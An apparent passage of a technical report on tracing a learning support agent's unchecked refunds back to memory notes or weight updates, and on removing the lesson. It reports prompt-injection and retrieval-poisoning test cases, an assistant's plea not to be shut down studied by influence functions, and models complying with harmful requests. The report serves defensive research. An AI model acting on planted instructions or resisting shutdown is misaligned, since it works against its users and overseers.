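It identifies both notes in both situations but, as the table shows, doesn't distinguish between the situations, so it can't show whether deleting one note would be enough. It also requires many runs. Twelve notes form 4,096 possible sets, and replaying each set 50 times takes 204,800 runs. Developers can instead sample random orders and add the notes one by one, which would take about 11,000 runs for twenty orders.

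For the shop, it makes more sense to test each note both by removing it and by adding it alone. That takes about 1,300 runs and distinguishes the two patterns in the table. It would still miss a case where any two of three notes are enough to cause the changed behaviour, since neither removing one note nor adding one alone would make a difference.

### Faster methods for long inputs

Many tracing tools avoid repeated replays by measuring the probability the model assigns to its recorded answer, which takes one pass through the model. This works better for a refund command, which looks much the same each time, than for a conversation, which could be worded in many ways.

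Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, separate text that caused an answer from text that merely supports it. The distinction matters here because the refund note never says to skip the lookup, so a search for supporting text might pass over it. *ContextCite* removes random subsets of the context, records the probability $f(v)$ of the original answer each time, and fits

$$\log\frac{f(v)}{1-f(v)} \approx b + \sum_i w_i v_i,$$

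where $v_i$ is 1 if sentence $i$ is present and 0 if not. The weight $w_i$ is the sentence's score. The fitting method favours solutions where most weights are zero, since usually only a few sentences matter, and this let the researchers score 98 sentences from just 32 subsets. When they planted malicious instructions in the context, the method ranked the planted text first more than 95% of the time.

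In *TracLLM*, Wang, Zou and colleagues (2025) combine halving with Shapley values. Their software divides the text into groups, scores each one, keeps the few with the highest scores, splits those and repeats. They compared it with other methods on Llama-3.1-8B in two situations. In one, they inserted a malicious instruction five times into a document of 10,000 to 18,000 words. In the other, the model answered from 50 retrieved texts after an attacker had added five false ones to the database. The table gives the share of flagged passages that were malicious and the average time per case, with ranges across three datasets.

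| Method | Long documents | Retrieved texts |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the model to cite its sources | 21–25%, 2–3 s | 61–74%, about 1 s |
| Removing one passage at a time | 17–21%, 182–464 s | 24–34%, 19–33 s |
| Sampled Shapley values | 68–79%, 418–1,043 s | 71–82%, 108–152 s |
| *ContextCite* | 72–90%, 362–648 s | 74–83%, 102–180 s |
| Testing each passage alone | 94–98%, 4–5 s | 75–87%, about 2 s |
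| *TracLLM* | 94–98%, 359–645 s | 78–89%, 96–144 s |

Removal did badly because the planted passages duplicated one another. Testing each passage alone was almost as accurate as *TracLLM* and took about a hundredth of the time on long documents. But that result depends on the attacks, in which one planted passage was generally enough to mislead the model. Testing passages alone would find nothing if they worked only in combination, a case *TracLLM* can handle. Wang and colleagues prove that *TracLLM* finds all the responsible texts when any one of them is enough, or when all are needed, provided the search keeps at least as many groups as there are responsible texts.

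*AttnTrace* (2025) uses the model's attention weights instead of removing text, and reports clearly better results than earlier methods. But attention isn't always reliable. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that a simple attention score did almost as well as *ContextCite* on Llama-3-8B but did poorly on Phi-3-mini. A developer could use attention to shortlist texts and then confirm the shortlist by removal.

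A shop that rents its model may not have access to the model's probabilities or attention. RAGForensics, which Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) present in *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, works without either. When a user reports a wrong answer, it retrieves the top texts for the same question and asks a language model whether each one led to that answer. It sets aside the texts the model flags and retrieves more until enough have passed. Repeated retrieval helps find duplicates that ranked too low to be in the original context. But the method relies on the language model's judgement, and the model might not flag a text that seems harmless, such as a cheerful note about quick refunds.

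### Tracing an agent's memories

*The Why Behind the Action* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses an example much like the shop's. A customer asks about a late parcel, and the agent issues a refund because its memory links refunds with high scores. The method reveals the agent's history one step at a time and finds the step that most increases the log-probability of the action. It then scores each sentence in that step by adding two quantities: how much the log-probability drops without the sentence, and how high it stays with the sentence alone. This combines the removal and addition tests, so it should handle duplicates better than removal alone.

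The top-ranked sentence was correct 94% of the time, compared with 81% for both removal alone and *ContextCite*. These percentages match 15 and 13 correct out of 16 and come from only eight agent histories, so the difference could easily be chance. A sentence counted as correct if five people agreed it was a likely cause, not if a rerun confirmed it. In Chen and colleagues' larger test, revealing the history step by step ranked the labelled cause of unsafe actions first 34% of the time, compared with 54% for removal.

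With many bad refunds to study, the developer can start by counting how often each note was in the context. If the refund note was there for 38 of 40 unchecked refunds but only 3 of 60 checked ones, the developer can identify it as a likely cause before running a replay. The counts don't prove it, because the software may always retrieve that note alongside another one that is the real cause. *MemAudit* (2026) also starts from a set of harmful events, and searches for a small group of entries whose removal reduces the harm. This requires the note store and a way to replay the agent.

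Reading the log can also rule out some notes as the cause. *Delivered, Not Used* (2026) decides whether an action counts as the result of a retrieved entry by looking at what the agent had written before the entry arrived. If the shop's agent had already decided to skip the lookup, the skip isn't attributed to the note. If the agent had only wondered whether a lookup was necessary, the log can't show whether the note caused the skip.

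Even after investigators find the note, they may not know whether the agent wrote it badly, retrieved it at the wrong time or misapplied it. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (2026) separates these failures by replacing parts of the memory system with perfect versions. Suppose the agent looks up the order, as it should, in 20% of test cases, and that this rises to 25% when it always retrieves the right notes and to 95% when testers supply the correct information directly. Most of the problem is then in what the agent wrote down. The researchers use such results to identify the stage that likely failed, not to divide the blame exactly.

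### Summaries that outlive their sources

Memory systems often rewrite what they store, so a changed behaviour may trace back to a note that did not come from any single conversation. The system in *Learning on the Job* merges a duplicate lesson into the existing one as supporting evidence, removes lessons that have decayed and writes new ones by generalising from groups of related entries. Replays might show that the note "upset customers get refunds without an order number" caused the behaviour, after the system had deleted the thirty notes it was generalised from.

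To trace the behaviour from a summary back to its sources, software can rebuild the summary without some of them and replay the case with each new version. Halving the set of possible sources each round can narrow thirty to one in five rounds, but the program that writes summaries also varies from run to run, so each round needs several rewrites. This works only if the log kept the text of the deleted notes. A developer who knows which text to look for can follow it forwards using a method from *MemoryDojo* (2026), a test suite for attacks on agent memory. A language model classifies each match as an exact copy, a rewording or a fragment. Comparing snapshots of the memory then shows whether the original entry has survived or later writing has carried its content into other notes.

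### When the world has changed

Behaviour can also become unsafe without the agent learning anything new, as it did in Zhang and colleagues' experiment when the permission rules changed. Replaying the edited programs under the old rules would have shown nothing wrong. Running the unedited original under the new rules, as a control, showed that the edits were at fault. The shop could likewise run the released agent, without its notes, on today's requests. If that agent also skips lookups, the notes are probably not to blame.

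The agent may have paid the refund because its lookup in the order database timed out. In a replay with a working database, no note would appear to have caused the refund, not even one that told the agent not to retry. Using the recorded tool results solves this as long as the agent makes the same requests in the replay. But after a note is removed, the agent may make a request that has no recorded result or ask the customer a new question. Software then has to simulate the reply, and the measured effect depends partly on how realistic the simulation is.

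The provider may also have withdrawn the model version that made the refund. Replays on its successor show how the notes affect the successor, which may respond to them differently. The shop should therefore run its replays soon after it notices a problem, while the old version is still available.

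## How is a changed behaviour traced to a weight update?

If the shop's agent learned to skip the order lookup through online fine-tuning, there is no note to remove, and replaying a bad refund only confirms that the current weights produce it. In his post for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Barez warns that it becomes harder to tell whether the original training, the later learning or both caused a harm. The developer can partly check this by running the released agent on today's requests, as when testing notes. If it looks up orders, something in the later updates was needed to produce the habit. The developer then has to find out when the behaviour changed and which conversations changed it.

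### Searching the saved versions

Suppose the developer has saved 1,024 updates, about seven months of releases at one every five hours. It runs the refund test on version 512. If that version still looks up orders, the change came later and the developer tests version 768 next; otherwise it tests version 256. Each test halves the range, and $2^{10} = 1{,}024$, so ten tests are enough. If the agent skips 2% of lookups before the change and 80% after it, 20 conversations per version would easily separate the two, for a total of 200 conversations.

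This search works if the habit appeared once and stayed. But an agent might pick up the habit at update 200, lose it at update 400 and pick it up again at update 700. The search would find the habit absent in version 512 and present in version 768, so it would end at update 700 and miss the habit's first appearance at update 200.

Gradual onset is a worse problem. If the share of skipped lookups rises evenly from 2% to 80% over all 1,024 updates, each update adds less than 0.08 percentage points. A search for the first version that skips half its lookups will still return an update, but that update contributed no more than the ones around it. The search may also return the wrong update, because an estimate from 50 trials has a standard error of seven percentage points near the halfway mark, equivalent to more than 90 updates. Barez expects refusals to change gradually like this, and imagines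 them wearing away over thousands of interactions.

Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (*MathaMAGICal*, 2026) found that skill emerged gradually when they trained small models to do arithmetic. Four saved versions of one model solved 0, 17, 89 and 174 of 200 test problems. A search for the point where the model first solved half the problems would have landed between the last two versions, long after the skill began to form.

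Many small updates can also add up to a sudden change in behaviour. Suppose the software always takes the action with the higher probability under the model, and the log-odds of skipping the lookup start at −2 and rise by 0.004 with each update. In tests, the agent checks every order through update 500 and none from update 501, though update 501 contributed only about 0.2% of the total rise in log-odds. The developer can detect the gradual change by recording the log-odds at a few dozen evenly spaced versions, which would show a steady rise.

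Missing snapshots limit how precisely the search can locate the change. If the developer kept only every 64th version, four tests narrow the change to 64 updates, or about 13 days of traffic, and narrowing it further requires retraining from the snapshot before the gap. Keeping fewer snapshots saves storage. At two bytes per weight, 1,024 copies of a 7-billion-weight model take about 14 terabytes, and several times that if each copy includes the running averages that many training programs need to resume exactly. The same number of 35-megabyte adapters takes about 36 gigabytes.

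### Estimating which conversations mattered

A single release may have trained on tens of thousands of conversations. An influence function estimates how much the behaviour would change if one of them had counted slightly more. Let $\phi(\theta)$ measure the behaviour, for example the log-probability of paying without a lookup on a set of test messages. The score of training example $z$ is

$$I(z) = -\,\nabla_\theta\phi(\theta)^\top\, H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta \ell(z,\theta), \qquad H = \nabla_\theta^2 L(\theta),$$

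where $\ell$ is the loss on that example and $L$ the average loss over all $n$ examples. Removing $z$ changes $\phi$ by about $-I(z)/n$.

Training on the example pushes the weights against the gradient of $\ell$, hence the minus sign. The Hessian, $H$, describes how sharply the average loss curves in each direction. One example can't move the weights far in a steeply curved direction, because the other examples hold them in place, but even a weak push moves them a long way in a nearly flat one. Multiplying by $H^{-1}$ accounts for this difference. The gradient of $\phi$ converts the resulting movement into a change in behaviour.

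Correcting for curvature with $H^{-1}$ can reverse which weights seem to matter. For example, a model might have two weights with curvatures of 10 and 0.1, a training example with gradient $(-2, -0.5)$ and a behaviour with gradient $(1, 1)$. The correction changes the score from $2 + 0.5$, mostly from the first weight, to $0.2 + 5$, nearly all from the second.

For 7 billion weights, $H$ would have 49 billion billion entries, so researchers approximate it. The crudest method leaves $H$ out and compares the two gradients directly. A more careful one, EK-FAC, treats each layer separately and replaces that layer's part of $H$ with a product of two much smaller matrices. For a 4096 by 4096 layer, this means storing about 34 million numbers instead of 280 trillion. Researchers also compress the gradients by random projection, or compute them only for an adapter.

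Some of the difficulty would remain even with an exact $H$. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) explains that the formula assumes training has settled at a true minimum of the loss, which language models rarely reach. An agent that keeps learning from new customers is presumably even further from one, because its training data keeps changing.

Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, were the first to apply the method to very large language models. They used EK-FAC on models of up to 52 billion weights, up from a previous maximum of 300 million. In one test, they looked for the training passages that most influenced an assistant's plea not to be shut down. In a model with 810 million weights, the top passages merely shared words with the plea, such as "continue" and "existing". In the largest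 model they shared its theme, and the top one was a scene from a novel in which a ship's computer asks its crew to stay. Influence was usually spread over many passages. The researchers searched only a fraction of the pretraining text and covered neither fine-tuning nor the attention layers, so the work is still far from explaining a behaviour that a model acquired recently.

### What attribution finds in practice

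The usual check on such scores is to remove random groups of examples, retrain, and compare the predicted changes with the real ones. The rank correlation between them is the linear datamodeling score, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means chance. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, reached 0.97 for an adapter on Gemma-2B when removing 1% of the data, while the older methods they compared did no better than chance. Their method works backwards through every recorded training step to calculate how the weight given to each example affected the final model, without assuming that training has converged. This takes three to five times the compute of the original training for each behaviour queried. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) is an attempt to answer many queries at once.

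Lee and colleagues found that this method fails over long runs. In an 86-million-weight model trained for 30,518 steps, the numbers passed backwards grew by 0.4% to 0.5% per step, until nearly 45% of the scores were infinite or undefined. Even after they capped that growth, the correlation was only about 0.2. Over 100 steps from a saved version of a larger model, it was between 0.86 and 0.99. These results suggest that the shop could use the snapshot search to narrow the change to one or a few releases, then use attribution to rank the conversations in that window. If the habit built up over seven months, though, each window will contain only a small part of the cause.

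Lee and colleagues also found that when they changed the random seed, batch size or optimizer, the rankings of individual pieces of training text were almost uncorrelated (at most 0.09), while the ranking of broad types of data stayed much the same. So a finding that a type of data, such as complaints about order numbers, caused the change deserves more trust than a finding that a single conversation did.

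A lesson taught by many examples is hard to trace back to them. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained adapters on invented facts, so they knew exactly which documents taught each one. With one document per fact, a method called TRAK recovered about 90% of the right documents, and another called EK-FAC recovered 70%. With 50 documents per fact, TRAK recovered under 10% and EK-FAC recovered 45%. They also taught invented rules for sending objects to queues based on a single attribute, which is fairly close to "if the customer complains, skip the lookup". No gradient-based method in its standard form recovered more than 32% for these rules.

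Part of the reason is that the gradient shrinks once a model has learned something well. If the model gives the correct token probability $p$, then

$$\nabla_\theta\big(-\log p\big) = (1-p)\,\nabla_\theta\Big(-\log\frac{p}{1-p}\Big),$$

so at $p = 0.99$ the ordinary loss keeps only 1% of the gradient that the log-odds would give. The tokens that state the lesson then contribute little, and averaging over the whole document buries them. Switching to log-odds and keeping only each document's highest-scoring tokens raised recall by 35 to 72 percentage points in their tests.

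Plain keyword search did well on the same benchmark because the facts and rules used distinctive words. The refund lesson has no such words, since it concerns a lookup that didn't happen. But the shop's software records tool calls, so a simple query can list every training conversation in which the agent paid without a lookup and got a good rating. I expect that list to be a better starting point than any influence score, though it can't show whether other conversations contributed.

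High scores may also reflect the topic instead of the behaviour. In *Concept Influence*, ordinary influence functions traced an answer about violent revenge to training text on subjects such as tax relief. Sindlinger and colleagues removed chosen grammatical patterns and facts from the training data of GPT-2-type models, which let them check whether the examples with high scores really contained the property in question. On average the examples were relevant, but many lacked the property itself. One way to sharpen the query is to score each example on two nearly identical texts and subtract:

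$$\Delta I(z) = I(z, s^{+}) - I(z, s^{-}).$$

In the shop example, $s^{+}$ would be a refund conversation without the lookup, and $s^{-}$ would be the same conversation with the lookup. The parts of the score that come from talking about refunds should therefore mostly cancel.

*Probe-Based Data Attribution* (Xiao and Aranguri, 2026) provides the closest real case. OLMo 2 7B, an open model whose training data is public, sometimes complied with a harmful request if the user added a harmless instruction such as a word limit, a behaviour nobody had planted. Its training data included 378,341 automatically built pairs of answers, each with one marked as better. In some pairs, the answer marked as better complied and the other refused. The researchers measured how the model's activations differed between the new and old responses, did the same for the two answers in each training pair, and ranked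 the pairs by how closely the directions of these differences matched. Removing the top 30,000 pairs and retraining cut the rate of harmful answers from 7.6% to 2.9%, compared with 6.7% after removing 30,000 at random. Ranking all the pairs cost about \$30, against \$320 for a gradient method and \$500 for a language model's toxicity ratings. However, both of the more expensive methods did better when only 3,000 pairs were removed.

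More than a third of the behaviour survived the removal of 8% of the data. Removing data had even less effect when Paulo and colleagues traced emergent misalignment to bad career advice. Removing the most influential fifth of the examples lowered the misalignment rate only from 45% to 40%, and training on the least influential examples still produced a misaligned model. When every example contributes to a behaviour to some degree, there may be no small set of examples that accounts for it.

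Different methods can also give different rankings. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could choose the method that supports their claim. A shop and its provider arguing over who caused the bad refunds should therefore agree on the method before anyone sees the results.

### Retraining without the suspect data

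Researchers treat retraining without the suspect examples as the standard of proof, because it tests an influence score directly. *Robust LLM Data Selection via Content-Invariant Gradient Attribution* (2026) notes that rigorous verification normally means leaving out one example at a time, which takes so much retraining that researchers turn to indirect tests. Leaving out single examples would also reveal little about the refund habit, because hundreds of conversations can duplicate one another, just as notes can. The developer has to remove the whole suspect group and compare the result with that of removing an equally large random group.

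Two training runs on the same data can produce different agents by chance, which complicates the comparison. Ilyas and Engstrom distinguish the effect of data on one particular agent from its usual effect. The first can be measured by retraining with the data order and every other random choice fixed, while the second requires averaging over many random orders. Paulo and colleagues measured the usual effect, training 12 models for each filter they tested.

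Reinforcement learning on live traffic adds a problem that didn't arise in these studies. After the agent learned to skip lookups in March, its April conversations contained skipped lookups, and those became training data too. If the developer removes only the March conversations and retrains on the rest, the agent will learn the habit again from the April conversations, and the March ones will wrongly appear not to have caused it. Removing every later skip as well could overstate March's effect, because some skips might have happened anyway. A true comparison would require April's customers to have talked to an agent that hadn't been trained on the March conversations. A developer can approximate this with simulated customers, but the strength of the evidence then depends on how accurate the simulation is.

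An example with invented figures shows roughly what repeating the training would cost. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight per token. The example assumes 7 billion weights, a billion tokens per release, and a processor that performs 400 trillion operations a second and rents for \$2.50 an hour, the price Xiao and Aranguri use. Each release then costs about \$73 to repeat, and all 1,024 cost \$75,000. Repeating all of them in twelve runs without the suspect data and twelve control runs costs \$1.8 million. If a snapshot from 20 releases back predates the habit, the 24 runs can start from it and cost \$35,000. For a model a hundred times larger, each of these costs would be a hundred times higher.

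### Per-user adapters

Proving the cause by retraining costs much less for an adapter trained on one shop's traffic. Under the same assumptions, with 5,000 conversations of 2,000 tokens each, one retraining costs at most 73 cents and all 24 runs cost less than \$20. The developer can therefore skip the estimates and test each suspected cause directly, retraining once without the conversations where the agent skipped a lookup, once without those where the customer complained, and so on.

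Estimates should also work better here. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) reports that several studies found influence functions fragile and inaccurate on large networks, and that some newer methods reduce the computation by using only adapter weights. Ilyas and Engstrom's 0.97 came from an adapter. At these prices, their method would cost between two and four dollars per query. But Yu and colleagues also trained adapters, so a small set of weights doesn't by itself make a repeated lesson easy to trace.

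The developer needs the exact base model the adapter was trained on. If the provider has since replaced it, a retrained adapter may behave differently for reasons unrelated to the missing conversations. Removal is also imprecise when the dataset is small. If 400 of the 5,000 conversations concern refunds and the agent skipped the lookup in 300 of them, removing those 300 leaves it with little practice at handling refunds, which could itself change its behaviour.

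### Test-time training

When a model updates its fast weights as it reads, the input is the training set. If the software resets those weights after each input, a new habit must come from the current input or from the interaction between that input and the released model. The developer doesn't need to have saved the intermediate weights, because rereading the same text from the same starting weights recreates them, provided the software can repeat its calculations exactly. For a 100,000-token input with an update every 1,000 tokens, a binary search over the 100 updates takes seven tests to find where the habit first appears.

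To test a suspect passage, the developer can let the model read it but switch off the weight update it would cause. This separates what the passage did through the weights from what it did through the attention window. The effects are hard to add up, though, because the model computes each update from weights that all the earlier ones have changed. To a first approximation, switching off the update from batch $t$ changes the final weights by

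$$\Big[\prod_{s=t+1}^{T}\big(I-\eta\,\nabla^2\ell_s(W_{s-1})\big)\Big]\;\eta\,\nabla\ell_t(W_{t-1}),$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and later factors stand to the left. Every later batch can shrink or enlarge the effect of batch $t$. Two passages may therefore matter a great deal in one order and hardly at all in the other, and removing an early passage also changes how the model learns from everything after it.

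If the growth that Lee and colleagues measured applied here, an effect would become about one and a half times as large over 100 updates, which is manageable, but the calculation would break down over tens of thousands. This extrapolates from ordinary training, since none of these attribution studies tested fast weights. Rereading the text is safer and takes one pass per test. The developer should first feed in the agent's recorded replies to isolate the direct effect, then let the agent write new ones to see the full effect.

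### How this compares with tracing in text

The costs below assume the invented figures above and, for notes, the replay counts from the earlier refund example.

| Design | Test that settles the matter | Cost | What it can prove | What the developer must have saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval memory, long context | Replay without the text | 40 to 1,300 short runs | This text caused this action | Exact input, tool results, model version |
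| Per-user adapter | Retrain without a group of conversations | Under \$20 for 24 trainings | This group usually causes the habit | One customer's conversations and ratings, their order, settings, base model |
| Test-time training | Reread with some updates off | One reading per test, repeated if the replies vary | This passage caused the action, given everything around it | Starting weights, full text, batch boundaries |
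| Online fine-tuning | Retrain from a snapshot without a group of conversations | \$35,000 to \$1.8 million, more for larger models | This group usually causes the habit, given the recorded later traffic | Snapshots with training state, all users' conversations and rewards, their order |

A developer who fine-tunes an agent on transcripts of its own work moves a lesson from the top row to the bottom one. Once training on a month of transcripts has copied the refund note's lesson into the weights, the agent will skip lookups even in a replay without the note, which would wrongly suggest that the note wasn't the source. The developer can detect this by testing the agent with the weights from before and after the training, each with and without the note. If the agent skips lookups with the old weights only when the note is present, but skips them with the new weights either way, the training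 has copied the lesson.

Tracing the behaviour from the weights back to the note is harder. Attribution might point to a few hundred transcripts, but the note won't appear in them if the developer removed the retrieved entries before training, as is normal when the aim is to save context. The log therefore has to link each training transcript to the notes that were present when the agent wrote it. Even then, the note may have been present in every refund conversation, so removing all the affected transcripts would also remove everything the agent learned about refunds that month. A fairer test is to have the agent redo the same work with its old weights and without the note, train on the new transcripts instead, and see whether the habit still appears. This takes a month of simulated customers and at least two training runs, whereas a few dozen replays before the training could have shown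 the same thing.

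## Can a bad lesson be removed?

After finding the note or conversations that taught the shop's agent to skip the order lookup, the developer still has to remove that lesson without losing too many good ones. Every design offers some way to do this.

| Design | How to remove the lesson | Good lessons lost with it | Where the lesson may survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval memory | Delete the note | None directly | Summaries, later notes, weights trained on the transcripts |
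| Long context | Cut the passage | None directly | The agent's later messages and plans |
| Per-user adapter | Detach the adapter | Everything one customer taught | Shared weights, if they also trained on that customer's conversations |
| Test-time training | Reset the fast weights | Everything learned from the current input | Text the agent wrote and will read again |
| Online fine-tuning | Restore an earlier snapshot | Everything all users taught since | Conversations kept for later training |

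Deleting text is precise but tends to miss copies. Restoring earlier weights removes the lesson from them completely, but also discards everything useful learned in the same period. Neither method recovers refunds the agent has already paid.

Removing the lesson also leaves its cause in place. Customers' ratings still favour quick refunds, so the agent will probably learn the habit again unless the developer changes the reward or blocks the note.

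### What deleting a note leaves behind

Agents write new notes, summaries and skills from old ones, so a bad lesson can stay in use after someone deletes the original entry. *MEMOREPAIR* (Zhao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens to everything built from an entry after someone deletes, corrects or replaces it. Six existing memory systems kept between 69.8% and 94.3% of the affected items in use. This weakens the usual argument for text memory, which is that someone can delete a harmful entry.

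Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane (2026), in *Forget the Lineage*, planted 71 secrets, such as door codes, in long conversations and had Qwen2.5-7B write notes on them to memory. After they deleted the messages containing the secrets, 60 of the 71 were still readable word for word in the model's notes. An attacker with every file could recover 70, partly from deleted rows that remained in the database. The memory system Mem0 also copies the text of a deleted memory into a history table. The deleted rows and history copies matter for privacy, but only the derived notes would affect refunds, since text in an unused part of a file never reaches the agent's context.

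Other results vary with the test. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes an audit in which, after only the raw records were deleted, about a fifth of the material could still be extracted from the worst-affected layer of memory. *Can Agents Forget When Asked?* (2026), a benchmark of 50 long dialogues, also found that deleted information could still be retrieved.

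Deleting every copy may not be enough either, because the agent can work the lesson out again. For each of the 456 secrets in *MemCut* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2026), about eight pieces of ordinary evidence revealed the secret only in combination. After the message stating the secret and everything derived from it were deleted, a model that read the surviving evidence still identified the secret in 85% to 99% of cases. When a language model chose ten more messages to delete, the figure was still 39% to 76%, although three well-chosen deletions would have been enough on average.

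The researchers designed the evidence to reveal the secrets, so these rates don't show how often this happens in ordinary use. But the refund lesson could return in the same way, because an agent that can still read the conversations that led to the note could write it again.

Asking an agent to forget information works less well than deleting it. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (Ohrimenko, 2026) found that models failed to delete information even when they claimed to have forgotten it. In *Forgetting Without Restarting*, an instruction to forget reduced leaks on ordinary requests, but at least one of six probing questions always drew out the information.

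### Cutting a passage from a running session

Deleting a stored note does not affect a session that has already loaded it. In the same experiments, agents revealed the information in 86% to 100% of sessions after the note was deleted, exactly as often as when it was kept. Cutting the passage out of the context did not reliably stop the leaks, which still occurred in 13%, 63% and 93% of sessions on three sets of tasks. The model had computed the keys and values for all the later text while attending to the passage, so part of the passage's influence remained in them.

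One test is closer to the refund case because it measured what an agent did rather than what it wrote. The agent chose between two similar providers after the user had withdrawn an earlier objection to one of them. Agents that had never seen the objection avoided that provider 32% of the time. When the researchers deleted the objection but kept the agent's own later writing, the agent avoided the provider 80% of the time. It never mentioned why, so a check that searched for the deleted words would have missed the effect.

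The remedy was to go back to the point just before the lesson entered and redo the rest. If the lesson entered at step $\tau$ of a session that has reached step $T$, this takes

$$T-\tau+1$$

steps. With 200 steps, a lesson from step 150 requires 51 steps of rework, and one from step 5 requires 196. The researchers prove that no method can guarantee an exact result with fewer steps in the worst case. In their tests on three small models, the repaired agents matched agents that had never seen the information. The same approach should work for fast weights, by reloading the values from before the bad passage and rereading what follows, but the paper didn't test this.

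As with the replays used for tracing, the result is exact only if the later inputs, including the customer's messages, would have been the same anyway.

### Deleting everything built on the lesson

For a store of notes, the strict approach is to delete every note that the agent wrote with the bad one in its context, and every note built on those. Ameur and colleagues tried this and could recover none of the 71 secrets. The cost depends on how much text the agent reads before it writes a note. If the developer removes a share $p$ of the original messages at random, and a note draws on $f$ of them, the note survives with probability

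$$(1-p)^f.$$

When 1% of messages are removed ($p = 1\%$), a note drawn from 4 messages has a 96% chance of surviving, and one drawn from 100 has a 37% chance. Agents that summarised whole sessions, with earlier summaries in view, wrote notes that each drew on about 182 messages. Removing 1% of the messages erased 73.0% of the notes, compared with 3.8% when the agent wrote notes from four messages at a time.

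The agent also answered better with the small-window notes in these tests, and it could replace lost notes by rewriting them from the surviving messages. With the whole-session notes, a score for how much its answers overlapped with the correct ones fell from 27.8 to 13.8 after the deletion and returned to 27.9 after 19 minutes of rewriting. A developer who expects to remove lessons should therefore have the agent, from the start, write its notes from short stretches of text.

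Rewriting takes time, and the agent may still be serving customers, so Zhao and colleagues first take every affected item out of use. They then rebuild what they can from clean sources and return only the items that pass a check. This depends on a complete record of which items were derived from which others. When they randomly removed 1% of the links in that record, 17.7% of the affected items stayed in use, because one missing link can hide every item further down the chain.

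### Restoring the weights from day 10

Suppose the agent learns through shared weights, picks up the refund habit on day 10, and the shop notices on day 40. Loading the snapshot from just before the habit began removes it within minutes, but also removes thirty days of good lessons. At one release every five hours, that is 144 releases. If the shop shortened its returns period on day 20 and the agent learned this only from its work, it will go back to quoting the old period.

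The developer can get the good lessons back by repeating the training without the bad conversations. At the \$73 per release assumed earlier for a model with 7 billion weights, repeating 144 releases would cost about \$10,500. That is affordable, but it is hard to tell which conversations are clean, because an agent that skipped lookups wrote all of them. Even its replies about late parcels might pass on the habit through subliminal learning.

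Learning from ratings causes another problem. The gradient formula requires the model being trained to have chosen the actions it learns from, but the restored model didn't choose the actions from days 10 to 40. The standard correction weights each example by how likely the restored model is to take the same actions, relative to the model that took them. If each of 20 actions in a conversation is 10% more likely, the conversation's weight is $1.1^{20} \approx 6.7$, and if each is 10% less likely, the weight is $0.9^{20} \approx 0.12$. A few conversations can then dominate the training. The alternative is to let the restored agent learn from new customers, which takes another thirty days.

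A sensible order is to restore the snapshot at once, repeat the training in the background, and release the retrained model only after it passes the refund test. Developers can also reduce how much they lose by restoring a snapshot. *RADE* argues that facts which change often belong in documents rather than in an assistant's weights. If the returns period is in a document, restoring old weights doesn't affect it.

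An adapter has the same difficulties on a much smaller scale, since retraining one costs less than a dollar under the earlier assumptions.

### Unlearning

Machine unlearning tries to remove one thing from a model's weights without going back to a snapshot. *FIT to Forget* (2026) distinguishes two kinds. Exact unlearning has to give the same result, statistically, as retraining from scratch on the remaining data. Approximate unlearning only has to come close, usually through some extra training. A simple version minimises

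$$L_{\text{retain}}(\theta) - \alpha L_{\text{forget}}(\theta),$$

where $L_{\text{forget}}$ is the loss on the material to remove, $L_{\text{retain}}$ is the loss on material worth keeping, and $\alpha$ sets the balance. The minus sign rewards the model for getting the unwanted material wrong. At the shop, the first set would be conversations in which the agent skipped the lookup. The second would need plenty of refunds with a lookup, because an agent that has only learned not to pay at once might refuse the refund instead.

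After unlearning, researchers usually check whether the model still produces the unwanted material and whether it has kept its other abilities. A harder test is to train the model a little more and check again. If the material comes back quickly, unlearning had hidden it rather than erased it. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) measures how fast the ability returns and compares this with how fast models that never had it learn it.

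Many methods fail the harder test. *SoK* (2025), a review, concludes that unlearning by the kind of formula above mostly suppresses knowledge, which further training can bring back. The new training data doesn't need to be harmful or even on the same subject. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) describes a case in which training on chemistry undid the removal of business knowledge. It finds that similar sentence structure matters more than a shared topic. A support agent could therefore relearn a removed lesson about refunds from conversations about kettles and parcels, because they are worded much like its conversations about refunds.

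The effects of some newer methods last longer. With the method in *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025), a model answered only 3% of questions about the removed facts correctly, even after further training. In a harsher test on other topics, the figure was 5% after 200 training steps and 15% after 1,000. *Invariance Makes LLM Unlearning Resilient Even to Unanticipated Downstream Fine-Tuning* (2025) presents another method, whose effect held steady as training continued while that of an older method, RMU, faded. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* gets better resistance by training a new model from random weights to imitate the unlearned one, which might suit a model released yearly but not one updated every five hours.

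Each update to a model that never stops training could bring the lesson back. At 100 steps per release, the agent passes the 1,000-step mark in about two days. The published tests are also milder than the shop's situation in one respect, because they mostly retrain on other material, while the shop's customers keep teaching the lesson that the developer removed.

Repeated removal causes additional damage. *FIT to Forget* reports that a model's abilities declined rapidly after only 25 removal requests with a basic method. *ICU-Bench* (2026) tested models that handle images and text with 100 successive requests, and found that later removals harmed other knowledge and could bring back what earlier ones had removed. According to *Adaptive Localization of Knowledge Negation for Continual LLM Unlearning* (2026), one reason is that each removal also weakens material due for removal later, so applying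 the same treatment to that material goes too far. The method in *Trajectory-Guided Forget-Recover Network for Continual LLM Unlearning* (2026) restores the model's complete state from before a request if the model loses too much ability, so even this form of selective removal needs a snapshot.

### Lessons stored in two places

An agent that has the refund lesson in both its notes and its weights needs repairs to both. Zhao and colleagues tested this with an adapter trained on the use of software tools. Unlearning in the adapter alone suppressed 85.7% of the material to forget, but 83.4% of the agent's actions still used withdrawn information from its store. Cleaning the store alone cut that figure to zero, but the adapter suppressed only 12.5% of the material. Doing both suppressed 86.4% of the material, and none of the agent's actions used withdrawn information from the store.

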